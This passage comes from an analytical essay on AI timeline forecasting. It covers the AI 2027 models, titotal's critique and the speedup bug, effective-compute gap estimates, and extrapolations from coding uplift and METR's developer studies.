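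| Assumption about time horizons | Reaches 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Reaches 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| Jurkovic's median inputs, with accelerating growth | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
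| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth soon levels off | Never | Never |

Titotal endorsed none of the curves. New data have since ruled out the two fastest, because the best 80% horizon in November 2026 was probably around 10 hours, far short of 1.5 months. So data eventually narrow the range, but in mid-2025 the choice of curve was largely a matter of opinion.

Mowshowitz pointed out that the forecasters hadn't chosen most of their parameters to fit past data, so they weren't overfitting in the usual sense. But forecasters who set parameters by judgment can choose values that lead to a particular conclusion. A commenter on the forum LessWrong suspected these forecasters had done this, and found their intuitions more informative than their equations.

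Lifland answered that he had tried not to adjust the inputs to match his beliefs but had probably done so to some extent. He agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the model. He defended the complexity as more transparent, because if the model left out an important factor, he would have to account for it by intuition, and nobody could see how he had done it.

He also said that the modeling had changed his mind, moving his expected date earlier at first and then, after the May 2025 revision, somewhat later. Kokotajlo gave a similar account of the scenario's date. His original median of 2027 came from arguments about training AI for long tasks and from a very crude early version of the benchmarks-and-gaps model. The finished model and some new evidence moved it to 2028. He said the team would have rewritten the scenario if the model had convinced them that 2027 was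 implausible.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, described the model as little more than a check that the scenario wasn't absurd. Kokotajlo thought this description was somewhat accurate but said it understated the model's influence.

These accounts show that the model was more than decoration, but they don't remove the suspicion. A modeler may not check a plausible result for mistakes as they would a surprising one. The speedup bug stayed in the code until titotal ran the model backwards. The forecasters had not done this before publishing, and they said they would have noticed the bug if they had.

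A shared model is more useful for finding out why people disagree. Schwarz prefers it to a forecast based on a general impression because people can estimate each part separately, enter their own numbers and update them later. FutureSearch roughly agreed with the others about saturation, so the forecasters could trace their disagreement to particular gaps, above all working without feedback. They could not have done this from the two dates alone, 2028 and 2032.

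FutureSearch's use of the same structure isn't independent evidence that the structure is right. Lifland recalls that he and his colleagues mainly asked its forecasters for numbers rather than criticism of the design.

Finding the disagreement didn't settle it either. In 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic all moved toward FutureSearch's later date, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), but Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back in early 2026. An overall date can change for many reasons, so these changes don't show who was right about any particular gap.

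The forecasters' intuitions about speed have held up fairly well so far. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. The scenario predicts a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At the estimated pace, the SC would arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028. But this is the forecasters' own assessment, and it covers the scenario's predictions in general, so it is much weaker evidence for their list of gaps than for their intuitions about speed.

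### The exchange with titotal

Lifland checked titotal's critique for factual errors before it appeared in June 2025. He and Kokotajlo replied in a comment and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They defended the model as the "least bad" one available and challenged others to do better. At first they wrote that the criticisms would not significantly move their overall median, but Lifland later edited this to say they plausibly would.

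One of the mistakes involved a graph on the *AI 2027* website that showed time horizons rising along a curve. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, had cited new AI results that matched the curve, but Titotal discovered that the forecasting model had not produced it. According to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%. The forecasters later found that the code for the graph didn't match the caption either, and they apologized.

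They added that the error had hurt their case. The published curve rose faster in 2025 than the model's typical path, so the new results would have looked better compared with that path. That may be true, but readers had still been judging the forecast by a curve that did not come from it.

A second dispute was about accelerating growth. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes 10% less time, then even infinitely many doublings take only

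$$T\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 10\,T$$

With the time-horizon extension model's initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The benchmarks-and-gaps model has the same property. Its doubling time at saturation is three months, so in these runs the time-horizon gap can't exceed 30 months of progress, however long the projects in the milestone are. Titotal called this "a weird curve, with some weird properties" and wanted strong evidence or theoretical reasons for using it, but did not think this property alone ruled it out.

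The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. This is reasonable, but it means users who change one input at a time, which the public code makes easy, can get misleading results.

The forecasters also defended the infinite horizon. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and that a horizon that becomes infinite by a finite date must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They concluded that they should have given accelerating growth more than their original 45%. The argument is sound for AI far beyond human ability, but it doesn't show that the acceleration starts at horizons between a few hours and a month, the range that matters for the time-horizon gap.

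The forecasters published a full response in late 2025. They reported that Lifland's median in the time-horizon extension model moved from August 2027 to November 2029 when they corrected every error and weakness raised by titotal and Peter Johnson, and a few they had found themselves. Fixing the speedup bug accounted for nine months of that shift. The probability of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

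They also added the disclaimer about intuitive judgment. Lifland had hesitated to add it in June because he feared general readers would conclude the forecast was useless. In November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median.

The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that warnings about AI need formal models and traditional peer review. Mowshowitz replied that a detailed public critique, followed by corrections, was peer review. A reader of his post objected that review normally comes before publication, and the timelines model had indeed received little review by then. Almost none of the scenario's reviewers looked at the model, and none raised titotal's criticisms. Lifland estimated that the model had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario. Nearly a million people had visited the website within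 weeks.

### Acting on a weak model

Titotal objected most strongly to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". In physics, a model needs a strong theoretical basis or a good match with existing data before anyone relies on it, and titotal thought this model had neither. Titotal suggested instead choosing plans that would work under extreme uncertainty and avoiding any that would fail badly if the forecast was wrong.

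The forecasters answered that people have to make such decisions anyway. Law school, for example, has a large initial cost and pays off over a whole career. Enrolling because the future of AI is too speculative to consider amounts to assuming that very capable AI is far away. Lifland would rather state a probability, such as a 10% chance that it arrives before graduation, and then decide whether the degree is still worthwhile.

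Commenters objected that a formal model can be worse than none, because its numbers can give an argument more authority than it deserves. For example, the economist Paul Samuelson repeatedly predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and European politicians used the paper *Growth in a Time of Debt* to justify spending cuts before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. One commenter suggested consulting many different models, including some in which AI progress stalls, and giving little weight to this one.

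Both sides favored plans that would still work if the forecast were wrong, but making such plans still requires a rough idea of the odds. Lifland noted that "extreme uncertainty" could mean a superhuman coder (SC) is equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years, which puts the chance of one within a decade at only 1%. It could also mean taking seriously the AI researchers who expect one within a few years. The two meanings call for very different plans.

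How much a model's errors matter depends on the decision. Suppose that preparing for an early SC gains *B* if one arrives and costs *C* if it doesn't. Preparing is worthwhile when the probability *p* satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If the possible gain from acting is nine times the possible loss, acting is worthwhile when the probability is above 10%. Saving more money or delaying a house purchase might be decisions of this kind, and they would still have been sensible after the corrections lowered the probability from 55% to 30%. If the gain is only 1.5 times the loss, the threshold is 40%, and the same corrections reverse the decision. Someone who gave up a career in June 2025 because of the 55% estimate would have had good reason to regret it by December.

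## Other ways to allow for what benchmarks miss

A forecaster who distrusts a list of gaps still has to allow for the difference between test scores and real work. They can require a much higher score, measure the missing progress in units of computing power, track how much AI already speeds up real work, or adjust the final date by judgment. All of these methods need fewer guesses than a list of seven gaps, but they make it harder to see which missing ability is causing a delay.

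### A higher threshold

The time-horizon extension model replaces the list of gaps with a longer required horizon. Lifland thought a superhuman coder (SC) would have to complete, with 80% reliability, real projects that take the best engineers about six months. He would want to see a 10-year horizon on METR's tasks to be confident that an AI could do that.

Lifland and Jurkovic count a work year as 2,000 hours, so this adjustment goes from 1,000 hours to 20,000, a factor of 20. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, it adds

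$$4.5 \times \log_2 20 \approx 19 \text{ months}$$

In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, Lifland's medians for every gap except the time-horizon and cost-and-speed gaps add up to 17.6 months, which is almost the same.

The two figures cover slightly different things. Part of the factor of 20 corrects for METR's human test-takers, who are slower than top experts. Lifland later suggested that this correction is fivefold, which would leave a factor of 4, or 9 months, for missing abilities. But the list of gaps also includes the growth of projects from one month to six, which the threshold model counts separately. Adding that growth to the 9 months gives about 21 months, so the two estimates are still close. Their agreement is weak confirmation, because the same person made both.

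The agreement also depends on steady growth. In runs where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon has doubled 12 times when it reaches 1,000 hours, and the next doubling takes less than six weeks. The factor of 20 then adds under five months. Vague requests and huge codebases are no easier in these runs, but the allowance for them is three quarters smaller than under steady growth. In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, the corresponding gaps stay the same size however time horizons grow.

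The right threshold is also very hard to judge. Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years, or almost 14 doublings. He admitted that 1,200 years sounds high but thought the difference between METR's tasks and real work could be that large. Jurkovic made no upward adjustment. He pointed out that the people METR timed had a horizon of only about 90 minutes by the same measure, so an AI might outperform humans at many coding tasks long before its horizon reached years.

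Suppose an AI reaches a one-year horizon and still can't work from a vague request. A forecaster who lists the gaps separately can lengthen the feedback-loops gap and leave the others unchanged, while one who uses a horizon threshold knows only that one year wasn't enough. Lifland gave significantly more weight to the benchmarks-and-gaps model because he thought it useful to model the gaps explicitly.

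### A gap in effective compute

*Effective compute* is the amount of computation used to train an AI, adjusted for better algorithms. If new algorithms need only a tenth of the computation to produce an equally good model, the same chips provide ten times as much effective compute.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used effective compute to measure the distance between two levels of automation. At the lower level, AI can readily perform 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their value. At the higher level, it can perform all of them. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably adopt AI for a task with less than a year of work on software and procedures. Davidson's best guess was that the higher level takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as the lower one, with a plausible range of 10 times to 100 million times.

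The evidence for this estimate is indirect. OpenAI used about 300 times as much computation to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the distance, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. Comparing AI with human brains suggests a much smaller factor, about 100. A brain 10% larger goes with about 5 more IQ points, so a brain ten times as large might add 120 points, which seems enough to cover the distance, and training a model ten times as large might take 100 times as much computation. But this comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, whereas AI can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. Davidson thought this unevenness was the main reason the distance might be large.

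The next step is to divide the distance by the speed. Davidson expected that, without help from AI, the effective compute of the largest training run would grow about threefold a year, enough to cover a factor of 10,000 in about eight years. His full simulation, which included AI assistance and uncertainty about the inputs, gave a median of about three years.

A larger gap delays the SC in Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmarks-and-gaps model, which starts from saturation and adds time. Davidson instead starts by estimating how much effective compute full automation needs. If that requirement stays fixed, a larger gap means that AI can do 20% of tasks earlier and has longer to speed up research, so full automation arrives sooner. In Davidson's simulations, shortening the period between 20% and 100% automation by two years delayed full automation by three years. The better approach depends on whether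 the forecaster has stronger evidence about the start or the end of the gap, and in 2023 Davidson had little direct evidence about either.

*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from Epoch AI, expresses the same gap as a fraction:

$$\frac{\log C_{100\%}-\log C_{20\%}}{\log C_{100\%}-\log C_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $C_{x\%}$ is the effective compute needed to automate *x*% of tasks, and $C_{\text{start}}$ is the effective compute of the largest training run when the simulation begins. If the fraction is zero, AI automates nothing until it can automate everything, and if it is one, automation begins immediately and advances steadily. The model uses 0.52, so AI starts to automate further tasks about halfway to full automation on a logarithmic scale of effective compute. If full automation needs more compute, the gap between that starting point and full automation also grows.

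Effective compute has an advantage over calendar time because a shortage of chips automatically lengthens the forecast. But a factor of 10,000 doesn't correspond to any particular ability. It could represent memory, planning or teamwork, and evaluators have no milestones to test along the way. Effective compute is also a poor measure of obstacles that more computation won't remove. For example, Davidson's model has no separate input for training data, and it assumes that full automation needs no fundamentally new kind of algorithm.

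### The model that replaced the list of gaps

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both April models in December. It forecasts when an automated coder (AC) could replace a company's coding staff, a slightly less demanding milestone than an SC.

The December model combines a threshold with effective compute. The forecaster chooses the time horizon that an AC would need. The model converts METR's trend from dates to effective compute and extends it to that horizon, which gives the effective compute an AC would require. A simulation then estimates when a leading company will reach that level, given its chips, its researchers and the help they get from AI. The model no longer uses RE-Bench or the list of gaps, so the chosen horizon has to allow for every ability the benchmark misses. A user who thinks even a very long horizon would leave something out can add a gap in effective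 compute after it.

With Lifland's median inputs, the December model predicted an SC in December 2031. The time-horizon extension model had predicted January 2027, about five years earlier, if time horizons grew at an accelerating rate, or September 2028, about three years earlier, if growth was steady. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference as follows.

| Change | Approximate delay |
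|---|---|
| AI assistance speeds up research less before the SC | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Limited computing power for experiments | 1 year |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

The largest change was to AI assistance. The old model left out diminishing returns to research. It also overstated the help from AI systems that were not yet SCs, and the bug in the speedup formula caused about half of that overstatement. Changes in how the model treats research, including the limit on experiments, account for about three of the five years.

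This doesn't show that the original gaps were too small, because the comparison is with a model that had no list of gaps, and most of the delay comes from slower progress rather than more distance to cover. The same corrections would have delayed the benchmarks-and-gaps forecast even if every gap estimate had been right.

The required time horizon remained a serious weakness. In December 2025 Kokotajlo was unsure whether an AC would need a horizon of one month or 100 years, a difference of about ten doublings. With his other inputs unchanged, replacing accelerating growth in the horizon with steady growth delayed the AC by five years, to 2034. Steady growth at the faster recent rate, doubling about every four months, gave a date of 2030.

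METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes this sensitivity. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and METR's alternative has 8. Fewer parameters make a model easier to understand, but its builder still has to decide how today's AI compares with AI that can automate research.

### Measuring the speedup on real work

Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he would rather extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, if the data existed. Engineers at these companies already deal with vague requests, enormous codebases and colleagues who want different things. If AI can't help with those parts of the job, the uplift is smaller. A forecaster who extrapolates uplift doesn't need to list the gaps, because they already affect the measurements.

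By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project preferred this method. Its simplest version has three parameters: the present uplift *u*, the uplift *U* that would correspond to an AC, and the time *d* in which *u* − 1 doubles. Subtracting 1 leaves only the improvement, since an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all. If the improvement grows exponentially, the wait is

$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

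Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an AC. The improvement (uplift minus 1) must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from the summer of 2026, the AC would arrive in spring 2028. The uplift at an AC was higher in the full AI Futures Model, at 32, but using that figure adds less than four months.

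The present uplift matters much more, as the table shows for an AC at 20.

| Present uplift | Wait if *d* is 5 months | Wait if *d* is 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 months | 31 months |
| 1.2 | 33 months | 23 months |
| 2 | 21 months | 15 months |
| 4 | 13 months | 9 months |

Some evidence supports every row. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound because a METR experiment found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research as a whole, and the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher.

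The doubling time is just as uncertain. The figure from Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in about seven months, which implies that the improvement doubled every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of the company's long-term trend. The surveys also used different methods. The earlier figure is the median among 30 heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo's estimate of 5 months partly reflects the views of Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the growth was slower.

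### Why uplift is hard to measure

The low figures come from an experiment that became harder to run as AI improved. In METR's early 2025 study, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. That August, METR began a second experiment, again choosing at random whether a developer could use AI on each task. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the 47 new ones took 4% less, which correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04. Neither reduction clearly differed from zero.

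Both estimates of the speedup are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they did not submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers. Some participants did unrelated work while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken. METR concluded that the data were only very weak evidence of how much the speedup had grown.

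Surveys avoid these problems but rely on people's impressions. In the early 2025 study, developers' estimates of AI's effect on their time were too favorable by an average of 40 percentage points. Surveys can also measure the wrong quantity. With AI, a researcher may build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if the dashboard isn't very useful, the research has hardly sped up. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers about both speed and value. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question.

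One version of the value question also covered other years. The median answers were 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. The improvement over 1 went from 0.3 to 1 in the first year, doubling about every seven months. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, this rate would put an AC in the second half of 2028. But the respondents expected the improvement to grow by only half in the following year, a doubling time of about 20 months, which would delay the AC until 2033. People may be bad at predicting exponential growth, but the forecasters' extrapolation still requires much faster gains than these users expected.

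The survey has weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and many participants were academics or students, not engineers at AI companies. METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew how often people overestimate such gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

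Even if uplift were measured perfectly, it would be hard to extrapolate to full automation. A reader of the AI Futures Project's update objected that making programmers much faster isn't the same as being able to replace them. If AI eliminates 95% of the work and people do the rest, coding goes 20 times as fast, but a company that dismissed its programmers would finish nothing. The full model deals with this by estimating the share of coding tasks AI can do and assuming it eventually reaches 100%. If the last few percent proved difficult, they would be a gap in the original sense, and today's uplift would be little help in estimating how long it would take to close.

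The limiting ability could also change along the way. Brendan Halstead, who works on the model with Kokotajlo and Lifland, thinks shortcomings in AI's honesty and judgment might hold back the AC more than shortcomings in its technical skill. These problems already reduce uplift, so the trend includes their effect so far. But if honesty and judgment improve more slowly than technical skill, the problems will matter more over time and the trend will slow.

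### Combining three anchors

The mid-2026 version of the AI Futures Model estimates the effective compute that an AC needs in three ways. One uses the present uplift and its doubling time, and another extends METR's time horizons. The third extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level that the forecaster expects when an AC arrives. The model makes a separate forecast from each and combines them using weights that each forecaster chose.

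The forecasters give uplift the most weight because they have a clearer idea of what uplift an AC would provide than of what time horizon or revenue would indicate one, and because they expect the uplift trend to be closer to exponential. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, and revenue is easier still. Revenue also reflects whether customers find AI useful for real work, but it depends on prices and on how quickly companies adopt AI. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years. The forecasters expected this growth to slow and used a median rate of five to seven times a year.

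The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking because he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results. Their agreement is some reassurance that the forecast doesn't depend entirely on one doubtful trend. But the methods use the same simulation of future research and computing power, so a mistake there would affect all of them. The forecasters also had dates in mind when they chose the inputs, which the AI Futures Project acknowledges could have biased them subconsciously. Lifland had also looked at the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift inputs.

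### Moving the date by judgment

The forecasters use their own judgment to adjust their models' dates. In April 2025 the benchmarks-and-gaps model's median for an SC was December 2028, and Lifland adjusted it to 2030 in his own forecast. In December 2025 he adjusted the new model's median for an AC from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and training data might run short. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

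An adjustment of this kind can cover problems that no parameter represents, including errors in the model itself. The speedup bug had made the model's date too early, so Lifland's first adjustment, which added a year or more, moved the date in the right direction even though he didn't know about the bug. He said he wanted a smaller adjustment the second time because the team had tested the new model much more thoroughly, but the two adjustments are about the same size in months.

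The disadvantage is that nobody else can check where the extra time comes from. If Lifland adds a year and a half for unknown problems and researchers then discover that agents coordinate badly, it is unclear whether the year and a half already covers that. The "other" gap has the same disadvantage, but at least it is separate from doubts about the code or the economy.

Adjusting a model's forecast by judgment doesn't always make the predicted date later. In December 2025 Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the range in both directions. He felt intuitively that an AC was no more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model. Davidson left his simulation's median of about three years almost unchanged and moved the 90th percentile from 12.5 years to 20. By contrast, Halstead thought the mid-2026 model was too confident. It gave him a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030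 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he reduced these to 60% and 80%.

### The 2026 forecasts and the pace of events

According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount. A news report, *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), gives Lifland's new median as mid-2030. The team moved its forecasts slightly earlier again in its mid-2026 update.

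Lifland's date is therefore close to the 2030 he gave in April 2025, but it is for an AC, a somewhat easier milestone than the SC he forecast then. His earlier forecast also allowed for some delays, such as a government slowdown. In mid-2026, the team decided that its forecasts would assume no such slowdown and that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible.

Kokotajlo also considered the team's estimate that events are moving 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, but he gave it little weight, and it moved his forecast only one month earlier.

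Most of the predictions behind that estimate don't depend on the gaps. The most relevant measure is how much AI speeds up software research, which has advanced much more slowly relative to the scenario than most of the other measures. That could mean the gaps between benchmark scores and useful work are larger than the forecasters thought. But part of the shortfall arises because they later lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario began.

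Even an accurate prediction of the AC's date wouldn't confirm the individual gap estimates. If RE-Bench saturation came six months early and the gaps took six months longer to close, the predicted date would still be right. The scenario's pace so far is also no test of its later stages, in which AI assistance speeds up research and the largest gaps close within months.
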